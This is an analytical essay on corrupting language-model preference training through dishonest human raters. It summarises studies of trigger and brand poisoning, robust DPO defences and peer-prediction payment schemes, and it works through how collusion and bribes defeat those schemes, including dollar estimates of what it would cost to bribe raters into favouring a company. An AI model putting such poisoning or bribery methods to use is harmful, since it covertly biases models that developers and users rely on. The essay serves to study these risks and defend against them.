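| False claim, forced choice | Hillel and colleagues | 100 (1%) | 2.5 |
| Trigger, chosen items | Pathmanathan and colleagues | 212 (0.5%) | 5 |
| Trigger, random items | Rando and Tramèr | about 2,100 (5%) | 53 |
| Named company or group | Baumgärtner and colleagues | 2,000 (4.6%) or 3,500 (1%) | 50 or 88 |
| General harm, chosen items | Pathmanathan and colleagues | about 10,600 (25%) | 266 |

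The experiments define success differently, so the table is only a rough guide. It also assumes that the rater gets exactly the items they need, and it doesn't cover what they would charge for each dishonest label.

Researchers disagree about whether the number of bad labels or their share matters more. Hillel and colleagues found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports the same for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from raw text. There, 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

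Rando and Tramèr lean towards the view that the share of corrupted labels matters more than their number, because two passes through data with 3% altered had less effect than one pass with 5%. But the second pass repeated the same labels instead of adding new ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical result that an attacker who adds comparisons may need a large number of them. If the number matters more, collecting more honest labels on other subjects would give a developer little protection.

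### Why scattered errors partly cancel

Suppose 1,000 of a project's 100,000 labels compare a critical answer about some company with a flattering one, and honest raters prefer the critical answer 60% of the time. If 1% of all labels are wrong at random, about ten of those 1,000 errors fall on these comparisons. Some of the ten favour the critical answer, so its share of the votes drops only from 60% to 59.8%. But if someone flips 101 votes for the critical answer, its share drops to 49.9% and the preference reverses, with about a tenth as many errors as in the random case.

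The mathematics of DPO supports the same conclusion. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analyse a simple model that describes each answer by a list of numbers. If v is the preferred answer's list minus the rejected one's, the comparison pushes the model's parameters by β(1 − σ(z))v. Here β is a constant, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and z measures how strongly the model already agrees with the original label. Flipping the label changes the push to −βσ(z)v. The two pushes always differ by βv, whatever the model currently prefers.

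If 1,000 flipped labels all push the model in the same direction, say towards flattering a company, and each has an effect of size 1, the total effect is 1,000. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about √1,000, or 32. Real random errors don't cancel this well, because honest labels tend to favour better answers and every flip weakens that tendency a little. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that honest feedback failed to outweigh the dishonest votes in their experiment because most of the honest feedback was about other subjects, so it pushed the model in unrelated directions.

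The company example needs few false labels, but it may need many raters. Suppose 100 raters each label 1,000 comparisons, which the vendor assigns at random. Each rater then sees only about ten comparisons that involve the company. If bribed raters always choose the flattering answer, the buyer needs just over one sixth of the votes on those comparisons, so it needs 17 of the 100 raters. They would cast about 170 votes for the buyer, or 0.17% of the dataset. An experiment that alters 0.17% of labels, all on one topic, could correspond to bribing 17% of the workforce.

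### Training methods that tolerate bad labels

Developers can adjust the training to allow for false labels. A method called robust DPO assumes that every label has the same known chance ε of being wrong. Let a be the ordinary penalty for the label as given and b the penalty for the opposite label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected penalty as

((1 − ε)a − εb)/(1 − 2ε).

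If the errors really are random, the b terms cancel on average, leaving the penalty that correct labels would have produced.

Bribed raters violate this assumption, and the correction can then make the result less accurate. If 25% of raters always report B, A's share falls from 60% to 45%. A developer who assumes a 5% error rate would then correct A's share to (0.45 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.10), or about 44%. The correction treats some of the remaining honest votes for A as errors, which enlarges B's false majority.

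Fu and colleagues tested robust DPO against deliberately altered labels, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The attack lowered the model's scores by an average of 28.6 points under robust DPO, 30.0 under ordinary DPO and 22.7 under another method, IPO. IPO's designers didn't intend it as a defence, but Fu and colleagues think it helped by reducing overfitting.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) relaxes the assumption to allow errors that all go one way, such as wrong labels that always favour the first answer. This suits a careless rater who always clicks on the left. It helps less with a rater who favours a company, because the answer that flatters the company can appear on either side.

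Other methods remove suspicious comparisons. The survey in *PORT* (2026) describes one that scores each pair with an existing reward model and drops pairs whose two scores are too close. This takes extra computation and passes on the reward model's mistakes. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried removing the 10% of comparisons that fitted the trained model worst, but most of the altered ones stayed in.

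Yang and colleagues' defence removes the comparisons whose two answers differ most, because flipping those labels would do the most damage. It doesn't try to identify which labels are false. In their main test, they flipped 30% of 160,000 training labels and measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean data, where zero means no difference. When the flips were on the most damaging comparisons, the defence reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack designed to steer the model towards a particular target, it reduced the distance only from 0.1296 to 0.1176.

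The first result is impressive, but the attack altered the kind of comparison that the defence removes. The developer also needs an upper limit on the number of false labels. If the limit is too low, the mathematical guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the developer discards good data. In further tests with smaller attacks, the defence could do more harm than good. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise finds that ordinary DPO outperforms the robust methods when the labels contain no added errors.

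Using separate data for each training stage may be more practical. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to rank answers from the language models they had corrupted. It picked few promotional answers unless most of the choices were promotional. They therefore recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the example answers.

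### How commercial training differs

In these experiments, the attackers chose which items to corrupt, and often wrote the prompts or answers too. When a vendor assigns the items, a rater would find it difficult to plant a trigger, because they can't add it to the prompt. Projects that ask raters to write their own prompts are more vulnerable. Anthropic collected data this way, and Rando and Tramèr used that data in their experiments.

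The experiments also left out quality review. Rando and Tramèr say they assume nobody checks for malicious labels. In their attack, a rater repeatedly adds the same odd word to prompts and then marks the more harmful answer as safer, which a reviewer could spot from a handful of examples. Reviewers would find it much harder to catch raters who favour one company in close calls, or who exaggerate their views because they sincerely want to change the model.

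Most of the models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest had 32 billion. Within that range, larger models weren't clearly more resistant to corrupted labels, but this may not hold for commercial chatbots, which are probably much larger. More training on the same data doesn't seem to remove the effect. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), a small image-and-text model trained with 8% of its comparisons altered showed the effect by the second pass over the data and kept it through the fifth. Developers usually collect new comparisons as a model improves, but none of these experiments tested whether that would help.

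Some companies may already give ordinary users' votes less influence than Hillel and colleagues assumed. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot in commercial use, reports that thumbs-up data was unsuitable for direct training because users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The chatbot's developers now use predicted thumbs-ups only as an extra score when ranking possible answers, which limits the effect of both honest users' bad habits and dishonest votes.

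However, a buyer might be satisfied with a much smaller change than these researchers were looking for. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the target name appeared in less than 10% of answers. In one failed attack, Coca-Cola appeared in 2.8% of answers, which could still be a great deal of advertising in a chatbot with millions of users.

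## The theory of paying raters for agreement

A flat fee per label gives raters no financial reason to read the answers. Gold questions can provide one, but many comparisons, such as which of two poems is better, have no trusted answer. Economists and computer scientists have therefore looked for ways to pay raters based on how their reports relate to other raters' reports. They call this peer prediction, and most of their results are theorems about what raters would earn under stated assumptions.

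Suppose Maya and Tom compare two chatbot answers, A and B, which are equally likely to be the better one. A rater who reads both carefully picks the better one 80% of the time, and the two raters' mistakes are independent. If Maya and Tom both read carefully, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. If the vendor pays each of them $1 per agreement, they each earn an average of 68 cents per item. If they both always say "A", they each earn $1 per item without reading anything.

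Honesty can still be stable. If Maya knows that Tom is honest, she earns 68 cents by reading carefully and 50 by guessing. But always saying "A" is stable too, because a rater who expects the other to say "A" does best by saying it as well. Game theorists call a pattern an equilibrium if nobody gains by departing from it alone. Always saying "A" is an uninformative equilibrium, meaning that the reports don't depend on what the raters saw, and here it pays more than the honest one.

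Agreement pay has another fault when one answer is usually better. Suppose A comes from a newer model that gives the better answer 90% of the time. If Tom prefers B, there is only a 31% chance that he is right and a 38% chance that Maya prefers B too. He would earn more by reporting A, even if Maya is honest. The developer would then lose the labels that show where its new model is worse.

### Scoring the forecast behind a rating

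*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; journal version 2005) corrected this second fault. Under its method, the payer turns each rater's report into a forecast of what another rater will report, then pays according to the forecast's score under a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their highest expected score when they state their true beliefs.

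One such formula is the Brier rule. In the version used in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016), a forecast that gives A a probability of q scores 2q − q² − (1 − q)² if the other rater says A, and 2(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² if not. When A is better 90% of the time, a report of B from Tom implies a 62% chance that Maya will say A, and a report of A implies 78%. If Tom really prefers B, the 62% forecast matches his beliefs.

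| Tom's report when he prefers B | Expected agreement pay | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| B (honest) | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| A | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Tom doesn't have to calculate anything. He only has to trust the payer to work out the forecast and expect Maya to be honest.

The payer must know in advance how often each answer is better and how accurate the raters are. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these probabilities from past ratings. That could be difficult in AI training because developers keep comparing outputs from new models, so past frequencies may no longer apply. A rater who knows that the payer's estimates are out of date may earn more by misreporting to compensate for the error.

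Peer prediction doesn't remove the uninformative equilibrium either. When A and B are equally likely to be better, the Brier rule pays about 0.80 for a match and 0.08 for a mismatch, whichever answer the raters give, so it still pays for agreement, only in different amounts. Raters who always say "A" get 0.80, more than the 0.56 that honest raters average.

Other payment rules share this problem with the Brier rule. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) cite a proof that when two raters report only their answers to a single two-choice question, any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays better. Kong and colleagues modified peer prediction so that honesty pays best on two-choice questions, but the payer still has to know the probabilities.

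### Asking raters to predict the crowd

Under Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), each rater gives an answer and predicts how other raters will answer. The payer doesn't need to know any probabilities. Each rater receives an information score of ln(x/y), where x is the share of raters who gave the same answer and y is the geometric mean of all raters' predictions of that share. This rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

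Suppose a very large crowd judges a pair in which A is better, and about 80% prefer A. Those who prefer A predict that 68% of the others will choose it, while those who prefer B predict that 32% will. The geometric mean of these predictions across all raters is 58%, so A is more common than expected, and raters who chose it score ln(0.80/0.58), or 0.31. Raters who chose B score −0.62.

A rater who prefers A thinks there is a 0.8 probability that A is the better answer. The expected information score is therefore 0.8 × 0.31 − 0.2 × 0.62, or about 0.13, for reporting A and −0.43 for reporting B. If everyone always says "A" and predicts that everyone else will too, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, and the information score is zero.

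The forecast score subtracts points for errors. In this example, giving it the same weight as the information score would cancel the whole 0.13, so honest raters score higher than constant ones only if the forecast score has less weight.

Prelec's method suits people who think they are in the minority, because an unpopular answer can still be more popular than predicted. But the raters must start with the same beliefs about the probabilities. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) points out that the original proof also needs an infinite number of raters, though later versions work with small groups. Asking raters to predict others' answers would still add work to every comparison, and Shnayder and colleagues doubt that people reason about probabilities well enough to do this.

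### Subtracting chance agreement

Raters usually label many items, so the payer can also compare their reports on different items. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh, uses this comparison to reward effort when the payer can observe neither the effort nor the truth. Its rule pays two raters for agreeing on an item they both judged, then subtracts a penalty if their reports on two different items agree.

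For example, Maya and Tom both judge item 1, Maya also judges item 2, and Tom also judges item 3. They each gain a point if their reports on item 1 match, and lose a point if Maya's report on item 2 matches Tom's on item 3. They don't know beforehand which items will count for the bonus and which for the penalty.

Two honest raters agree on a shared item with probability 0.68. On different items, their preferences are independent, so they agree half the time. An honest rater therefore earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 points on average.

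| What Maya and Tom do | Agreement on the shared item | Agreement on different items | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "A" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both say "A" at random 70% of the time | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Maya is honest, Tom always says "A" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both report the opposite of what they think | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Maya is honest, Tom reports the opposite | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |

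Reports that ignore the answers earn nothing on average, however often they match. The rule also rewards raters for honestly reporting an unpopular preference. If A is better 90% of the time and Tom prefers B, his report of B has a 38% chance of matching Maya's report on the same item and a 26% chance of matching her report on a different item, so it earns 0.12 on average. Reporting A would lose him 0.12 on average.

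The overall reward for honesty is much smaller in this lopsided case because honest raters often agree by chance. Their ratings still match 68% of the time on the same item, but they also match about 62% of the time on different items, which leaves a reward of only 0.06 points. A payer would need to triple the value of a point to give raters the same incentive to read the items.

Even when the answers are evenly matched, a point must be worth more than $10 if a rater values the effort of careful reading at 90 cents per item and half of the items count for the bonus. An honest rater would lose a point on 16% of the bonus items through bad luck, though the payer could add a fixed fee so that nobody ends up owing money. Over 100 bonus items, honest raters would average 18 points, typically give or take about seven. Over ten bonus items, a careless rater could easily earn more than a careful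 one.

### Scales with more than two answers

Many preference tasks use a scale, such as the eight-point scale in some early RLHF work. Paying raters only for exact matches can encourage them to ignore part of the scale.

Suppose Maya and Tom can choose "A strongly", "A slightly", "B slightly" or "B strongly". They still pick the right side 80% of the time, but choose between "strongly" and "slightly" at random. Their reports match exactly on 34% of shared items and 25% of different ones, so honest reports earn the difference, 0.09. If they agree never to use "slightly", they earn 0.18. This loses no information here because the strengths were random, but raters can gain by merging neighbouring answers whenever those answers tend to occur together on shared items, even if the distinction is useful.

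Shnayder and colleagues solve this with a rule called correlated agreement. It counts two answers as matching if they occur together on the same item more often than chance would predict. To find these pairs, the payer uses a table of correlations, the Delta matrix. The entry for answers i and j is

Δᵢⱼ = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j),

where P(i, j) is the probability that the first rater sees i and the second sees j on the same item, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. For the four-point scale, the matrix is:

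| | A strongly | A slightly | B slightly | B strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A strongly** | +0.0225 | +0.0225 | −0.0225 | −0.0225 |
| **A slightly** | +0.0225 | +0.0225 | −0.0225 | −0.0225 |
| **B slightly** | −0.0225 | −0.0225 | +0.0225 | +0.0225 |
| **B strongly** | −0.0225 | −0.0225 | +0.0225 | +0.0225 |

Any two answers on the same side now count as a match. As before, the payer awards a point for a match on a shared item and subtracts one for a match between answers to different items. Honest raters earn 0.18, the sum of the positive entries, and dropping "slightly" no longer raises their pay.

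No strategy pays more than honesty. Average pay is always a sum of entries from the matrix, and the raters' strategies determine which entries they collect. Honest raters collect every positive entry and no negative ones, which gives the largest possible sum. If one rater always gives the same answer, the pair collects whole columns or rows, each of which sums to zero, so their average pay is zero.

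The rule doesn't always pay more for honesty than for every alternative. In this example, raters who drop "slightly" earn as much as honest ones, so the payer can't count on learning how strong their preferences are.

Shnayder and colleagues studied how common overlapping answers are, using 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses had given each other's work on 104 questions. Exact matching is safe only if one rater's answer makes another rater more likely to give the same answer and less likely to give any other. This held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with four or five. Preference scales are probably similar, since a rater who sees a slight advantage should expect others to see a slight or a strong one.

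The payer needs to know which entries are positive, but not their exact size. The payer can also estimate the entries from the reports, using half of the items to set the rule for the other half. This gives only an approximate guarantee, and the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so an eight-point scale needs 64 times as many items as a two-way choice.

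### Paying by determinants

Kong and Schoenebeck showed that several of these methods share an idea, which is to pay a rater for how much information their reports contain about another rater's. The measures of information they use can't increase when a rater garbles or discards what they saw. But estimating these measures without prior knowledge required an unlimited number of items. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that works with as few as two items per possible answer, or four for a choice between A and B.

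The payer takes the items that Maya and Tom have both judged and splits them into two groups. For each group, it counts how often they both said A (n₁), Maya said A and Tom said B (n₂), Maya said B and Tom said A (n₃), and both said B (n₄). It then calculates n₁n₄ − n₂n₃, the determinant of the two-by-two table of counts. Each rater's pay is the product of the two groups' determinants.

If Maya always says "A", then n₃ and n₄ are zero, so her pay is zero too. With four items, two in each group, the average determinant for honest raters is 2 × (0.34² − 0.16²) = 0.18. The groups are independent, so their average pay is 0.18², or 0.0324 points.

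Because the rule multiplies the two determinants, it can reward raters whose tastes are opposed. In one of Kong's examples, two people mostly disagree and their determinants are −6 and −4, so the product is 24 and both get paid. If Maya reads only half the items and answers "A" on the rest, both of her determinants halve on average, and her pay falls to a quarter.

The guarantee about average pay holds with four items, but four are too few in practice. An honest pair would earn nothing from 92% of such batches. If reading an item takes 90 cents' worth of effort, a point would have to be worth about $111 to cover the effort of reading four. Larger batches make the payments less erratic.

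With enough items, the payer could also use the payments to identify the better raters. Kong proves that if at least three raters give useful reports and their errors are independent, differences in average pay are proportional to differences in how closely their reports track the truth. The payments would therefore partly replace gold questions, which require trusted answers.

The drawback is that the rule pays Maya the same if she alone swaps A and B in all her labels, even though the developer would then be training on the wrong preferences. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) gives a general condition that explains why. A payer who doesn't know whether two raters have similar or opposite tastes can't distinguish a reversed report from an honest difference of opinion. The rule therefore gives Maya no financial reason either to reverse her labels or to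 avoid doing so, and a small bribe could be enough to sway her.

### Three meanings of truthful

The papers use "truthful" for guarantees of different strength. All of them concern average pay, and none means that the raters' judgements are correct.

- A rule is truthful if honesty pays each rater at least as much as any other strategy when everyone else is honest. This is the same as being incentive compatible.
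- A rule is informed-truthful if no combination of strategies pays more than everyone being honest, and every combination in which someone's reports ignore what they saw pays strictly less.
- A rule is dominantly truthful if honesty pays each rater at least as much as any other strategy, whatever the others do. It must also pay strictly more than any strategy except relabelling the answers, provided that at least one rater with related judgements is honest.

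Simple agreement pay is truthful when A and B are evenly matched, since honesty is the best response to an honest partner. It isn't informed-truthful, because two raters can both earn more by always saying "A". Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule removes that incentive but isn't dominantly truthful. If Tom reports the opposite of what he thinks, Maya loses 0.18 by being honest and gains 0.18 by also reporting the opposite of what she thinks. Under the determinant rule, she earns the same either way.

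A rule can also be dominantly truthful without being informed-truthful. Suppose a vendor uses the determinant rule, but also gives each rater $1 whenever the other says "A". Neither rater can affect their own bonus, so honesty remains the best choice for each, whatever the other does. But if both always say "A", they each get $1 per item, whereas honest raters get about 50 cents and a small determinant payment. Kong's original rule has no such bonus and satisfies both definitions.

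| Rule | What raters report | Items needed | What the payer must know | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | An answer | 1 | All the probabilities | Truthful |
| Bayesian truth serum | An answer and a forecast | 1, with a very large crowd | Nothing, but raters must share prior beliefs | Truthful, and no equilibrium has higher total pay |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | One of two answers | 3 between two raters | That honest reports tend to agree | Informed-truthful |
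| Correlated agreement | One of several answers | 3 between two raters | Which answers tend to go together | Informed-truthful |
| Determinant rule | One of several answers | 2 per possible answer | Nothing | Informed-truthful and dominantly truthful |

Even when telling the truth is a dominant strategy, raters may not make an effort. If all the other raters say "A" without reading, Maya earns nothing under the determinant rule whatever she does, so she has no reason to read. Kong acknowledges that no rule of this kind can make effort worthwhile when nobody else is trying.

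### Assumptions that matter for preference labels

All these rules assume that raters care only about their pay from the vendor, which isn't true of a rater who has taken a bribe. Several other assumptions could fail even if nobody outside the project is involved.

The rules that compare different items assume that the items look alike to raters before they read them, but preference data often mixes easy and hard comparisons. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays careful raters about 0.41 points for each easy item if they are right 95% of the time, but only 0.005 for each hard item if they are right 55% of the time. Raters who can spot the hard items at a glance therefore have almost no reason to read them properly, even though these may be the labels the developer needs most.

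The proofs also assume that each rater uses the same strategy for every item. Shnayder and colleagues show that for their rule and Dasgupta and Ghosh's, the payer can achieve the same effect by shuffling the items separately for each rater. Raters then can't coordinate on a plan such as "answer A on odd-numbered items", because one rater's third item may be another's eighth. The shuffling proof doesn't cover the determinant rule, so Kong assumes consistent strategies. Shuffling doesn't help if raters choose their strategy based on an item's content.

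Independent judgement is harder to ensure. Suppose Maya and Tom both pick the longer answer without reading, and the longer answer is equally likely to be A or B. Their choices match on every shared item but only half the time across different items, so they earn 0.50 points under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, compared with 0.18 for rating honestly. Under the determinant rule, their pay for four items rises from 0.03 to 0.25. Two raters who copied the same chatbot's choices would do as well. Shnayder and colleagues show that correlated agreement withstands such shortcuts if the intended judgement produces more correlation than any alternative. That condition is unlikely to hold when careful readers often disagree and the shortcut is obvious to everyone.

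Most of these rules work best when raters disagree because they make mistakes, not because they have different tastes. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer the more formal answer, 40% always prefer the more casual one, and the formal answer is equally likely to be labelled A or B. A rater who prefers casual answers agrees with a randomly chosen rater 40% of the time on shared items and 50% of the time on different ones. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, this rater scores −0.10 points on average for answering honestly and +0.10 for pretending to prefer the formal answer. A vendor that used the rule with raters recruited to represent a range of views would be paying some of them to hide those views.

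Miller and colleagues suggest using past ratings to estimate the different types of rater, then adjusting the forecasts accordingly. The determinant rule doesn't need these estimates, because it pays two raters with opposite tastes as much as two with the same taste. But each pair must rate at least four of the same items, and many more for their pay to be reliable. A rater whose taste is unrelated to everyone else's also earns nothing, even if sincere.

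## When raters collude or take bribes: limits of agreement payments

The payment rules described so far stop two raters from profiting by always saying "A", but not from agreeing on a cleverer plan or taking money from someone other than the vendor. Most of the research on these two problems concerns online reviews and blockchain votes, but the same arithmetic applies to preference labels.

### Which groups of colluders a rule can resist

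*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009; online version 2014) uses the example of customers reviewing a plumber. The customers think there is an 80% chance that he is good. A good plumber satisfies 90% of customers and a bad one 15%. The review site pays for a review only if it matches another customer's, at $1.54 for a positive match and $2.62 for a negative one. If the other customers are honest, each reviewer expects to earn $1 more by telling the truth than by lying. But honest reviewers average about $1.40 each, and they would each get $2.62 if they all agreed to post negative reviews.

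The remedy needs at least four reviews. The site pays a reviewer when all but one of the others agree with the review, and pays a tiny amount for disagreeing when all the others agree with each other. Even a good plumber sometimes disappoints a customer, so honest reviews are often nearly unanimous, but not quite. If everyone plans to write the same review, each reviewer earns nothing by following the plan and a little by breaking it.

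What a payment rule can achieve depends on how many reviewers collude, how well they coordinate and whether they share their earnings.

| Who colludes | How | Can a payment rule resist? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All follow the same plan | Yes, with four or more reviews |
| Everyone | Different plans, agreed before seeing the work | Partly: lying can be stable, but some colluders lose by it |
| Everyone | Different plans, agreed after seeing the work | No |
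| Everyone | They share their earnings | No |
| Some | All follow the same plan | Probably: simulations always found a rule, but there is no proof |
| Some | Different plans | Yes, up to a limit |
| Some | One person controls all their accounts | Yes, if at least one other review is honest, but it can be very expensive |

When colluders follow different plans, how many a payment rule can withstand depends on how strong a guarantee the site wants. Jurca and Faltings prove that if more than half of the reviewers collude, no rule can make honesty each colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders write, because the colluders have enough reviews to offset any pattern in the honest ones. If it is enough for honesty to be the colluders' only equilibrium, Jurca and Faltings's four-review rule works when three of the four reviewers collude.

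To see how often a rule could reach the one-half limit, Jurca and Faltings generated 5,000 random problems and looked for suitable payments in groups of 5 to 25 reviewers. They found them in more than 95% of problems at every group size, from 99.98% with five reviewers to 96.3% with 25. Resisting collusion added almost nothing to the cost when fewer than a third of the reviewers colluded. Above a third, the cost rose exponentially, and they consider most of those rules impractical.

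These results assume that reviewers have only two possible opinions, that the site knows all the probabilities and how many people are colluding, and that everyone outside the coalition is honest. A labelling vendor would rarely know the probabilities for a new model's outputs, and many preference items get fewer than four labels.

The result about one person with many accounts would be reassuring if that person wanted only the site's payments, as Jurca and Faltings assume. But some people in the account trade claim to control dozens of accounts, and someone who also sells influence over the outcome has another source of income.

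### Plans that depend on the item

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, Maya and Tom each earned 0.18 points per item for reading carefully. If they instead agree to answer "A" on odd-numbered items and "B" on even-numbered ones, they match on every shared item and on half of the pairs of different items, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points per item.

Shuffling the items defeats this plan, but raters can switch to any feature they can both see, such as which answer is longer, and earn just as much.

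*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, which introduced the rule, assumes that raters can't collude because they don't know who else is judging the same items. Secrecy would stop Maya from messaging Tom, but if many raters already favour longer answers, she can do the same and often match her partner without knowing who it is. Jurca and Faltings imagine a public blog that posts the most profitable plan. A worker forum could do the same for a labelling project, and some raters would find the shortcut on their own.

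Raters who choose the longer answer to earn more are colluding if they coordinate and shirking if they act independently. These raters don't care what the model learns, but an outsider who does could exploit the same weakness by getting raters to favor answers with a different feature, such as a company's name.

### What a bribe would cost

Suppose someone wants raters to report "A" on every comparison that mentions a certain company, and call these the marked items. Let b be the number of dollars the vendor pays per point under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Each report counts once towards a bonus and once towards a penalty, so it earns, on average,

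b × (chance that the partner gave the same answer to this item − chance that the partner gives that answer to another item).

Suppose honest raters prefer A on half of the marked items, and marked items are rare. Two honest raters agree on a shared item 68% of the time. If everyone else is honest, a rater who always reports "A" on marked items matches the partner half the time and earns nothing on average, while an honest rater earns 0.18b. Lying this way costs the rater 0.18b per marked item. The whole loss comes from the half of the marked items where the rater prefers B, at 0.36b each.

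Now suppose that a share c of the other raters on these items also report "A" every time. A liar always matches another liar, and an honest rater matches a liar only half the time. The average pay per marked item is then:

- for lying, b[c(1 − 0.5) + (1 − c)(0.5 − 0.5)] = 0.5cb
- for honesty, b[c(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − c)(0.68 − 0.5)] = 0.18(1 − c)b

| Share of the others who lie | Pay for lying | Pay for honesty |
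|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.18b |
| 10% | 0.05b | 0.16b |
| 26.5% | 0.13b | 0.13b |
| 50% | 0.25b | 0.09b |

Raters earn the same by lying as by being honest when c = 0.18/0.68, or about 26%. Above that share, lying earns them more even if nobody bribes them. The same threshold applies to habitually choosing the longer answer, which also saves raters the effort of reading.

The calculation assumes that the vendor pairs raters at random, that honest raters' mistakes are independent, that everyone can recognise a marked item, and that marked items are rare. If half of all items were marked, the liars would say "A" so often that the penalty would grow, and the threshold would rise to about 42%. If every item were marked, lying would never be profitable. But a buyer can avoid the growing penalty by asking for whichever answer flatters the company, A or B. The liars then say "A" no more often than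 anyone else, so the penalty stays the same however many items are marked.

The threshold also rises if the buyer wants answers that honest raters dislike. If the flattering answer is always the worse one, a lone liar loses 0.48b per marked item, and lying is profitable without a bribe only when more than 37.5% of the other raters also lie.

Inverting every report pays only when more than half of the raters do it. If a share i of raters invert, an honest rater earns 0.18(1 − 2i)b and an inverter earns the negative of that. The threshold is higher than for raters who follow a mark because inverters start from their own fallible judgements and so agree with one another on only 68% of shared items, while raters who follow a mark agree every time.

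Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, prove a similar one-half limit for people who submit trained classifiers instead of labels. If the honest classifiers are as accurate as the best possible one, correlated agreement keeps rewarding honesty as long as adversaries make up less than half of the participants. If the honest classifiers are right 80% of the time and the best possible one is always right, their formula lowers the limit to 37.5%. Neither limit can be relied on in the 26% case, where the liars coordinate on something other than the correct answer.

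The loss from lying could be small. Suppose b is $10, so careful raters average $1.80 per item, and reading an item takes 90 cents' worth of effort. A lone liar gives up $1.80 in pay but may save most of the 90 cents, so a bribe between $0.90 and $1.80 per item would cover the difference. In the earlier example of a company that appeared in 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons, a buyer needed about 170 votes from 17 of 100 raters to reverse a 60 to 40 preference. Those votes would cost roughly $150 to $300 in bribes.

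Those 17 raters fall short of the 26% needed to make lying profitable without bribes, so the buyer could reverse the preference but would have to keep paying them.

### A bribe that may never have to be paid

A buyer might not have to pay at all. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a scheme that Andrew Miller devised against SchellingCoin, a proposed system for putting facts on a blockchain. SchellingCoin users vote on whether a statement is true, and those in the majority each receive a reward, P. Users who expect others to vote honestly do best by voting honestly too.

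The attacker promises to pay P plus a small extra amount, ε, to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins.

| | You vote for the true answer | You vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the true answer | P | P + ε, from the attacker |
| Most others vote for the false answer | 0 | P, from the system |

Voting for the false answer now pays more whatever the others do. If everyone votes for it for that reason, the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing. This works even if all the voters are sure the attack will fail, because the attacker has promised to cover their losses if it does.

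With 1,000 voters, a reward of $1 and an extra 10 cents, the most the attacker could owe is about $549, if 499 people took the offer and the attack narrowly failed. But voters have to believe the attacker would pay. To convince them, Buterin suggests using a contract that runs automatically on a blockchain, a trusted escrow provider or the attacker's own reputation.

A blockchain contract can exchange a bribe for the requested act automatically, because people can often prove cryptographically that they broke a blockchain's rules as requested (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025). A rater at a labelling vendor has no such proof.

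One of several repairs Buterin considers is to make voters put down a large deposit and to take more of it from the minority when the vote is close. An attacker must then promise more than the deposit. This would be a poor fit for preference labels, where close votes usually mean that honest people disagree. If three raters who are each right 80% of the time judge an item, each has a 16% chance of being outvoted by the other two and would then forfeit part of the deposit despite judging honestly.

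Voters could also try to exploit the attacker. If 51% vote for the true answer and 49% for the false one, the true answer wins and the attacker has to pay the 49%. This outcome earns voters the most as a group, but each person in the 51% would earn more by switching. When enough of them switch, the false answer wins.

A similar promise would, in theory, work against Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. The buyer could offer a little over 0.36b for every marked item on which a rater gives the flattering answer, payable only if fewer than 26% of the raters join in. A rater who believed the offer would gain by joining, no matter how many others did. If more than 26% joined, the vendor's payments would reward them and the buyer would owe nothing.

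In paid feedback, however, nobody outside the vendor could count how many raters had accepted the buyer's offer, so raters couldn't tell whether the buyer owed them anything. The buyer would also have to tell a large part of the workforce about the offer, and any rater who heard about it could report it.

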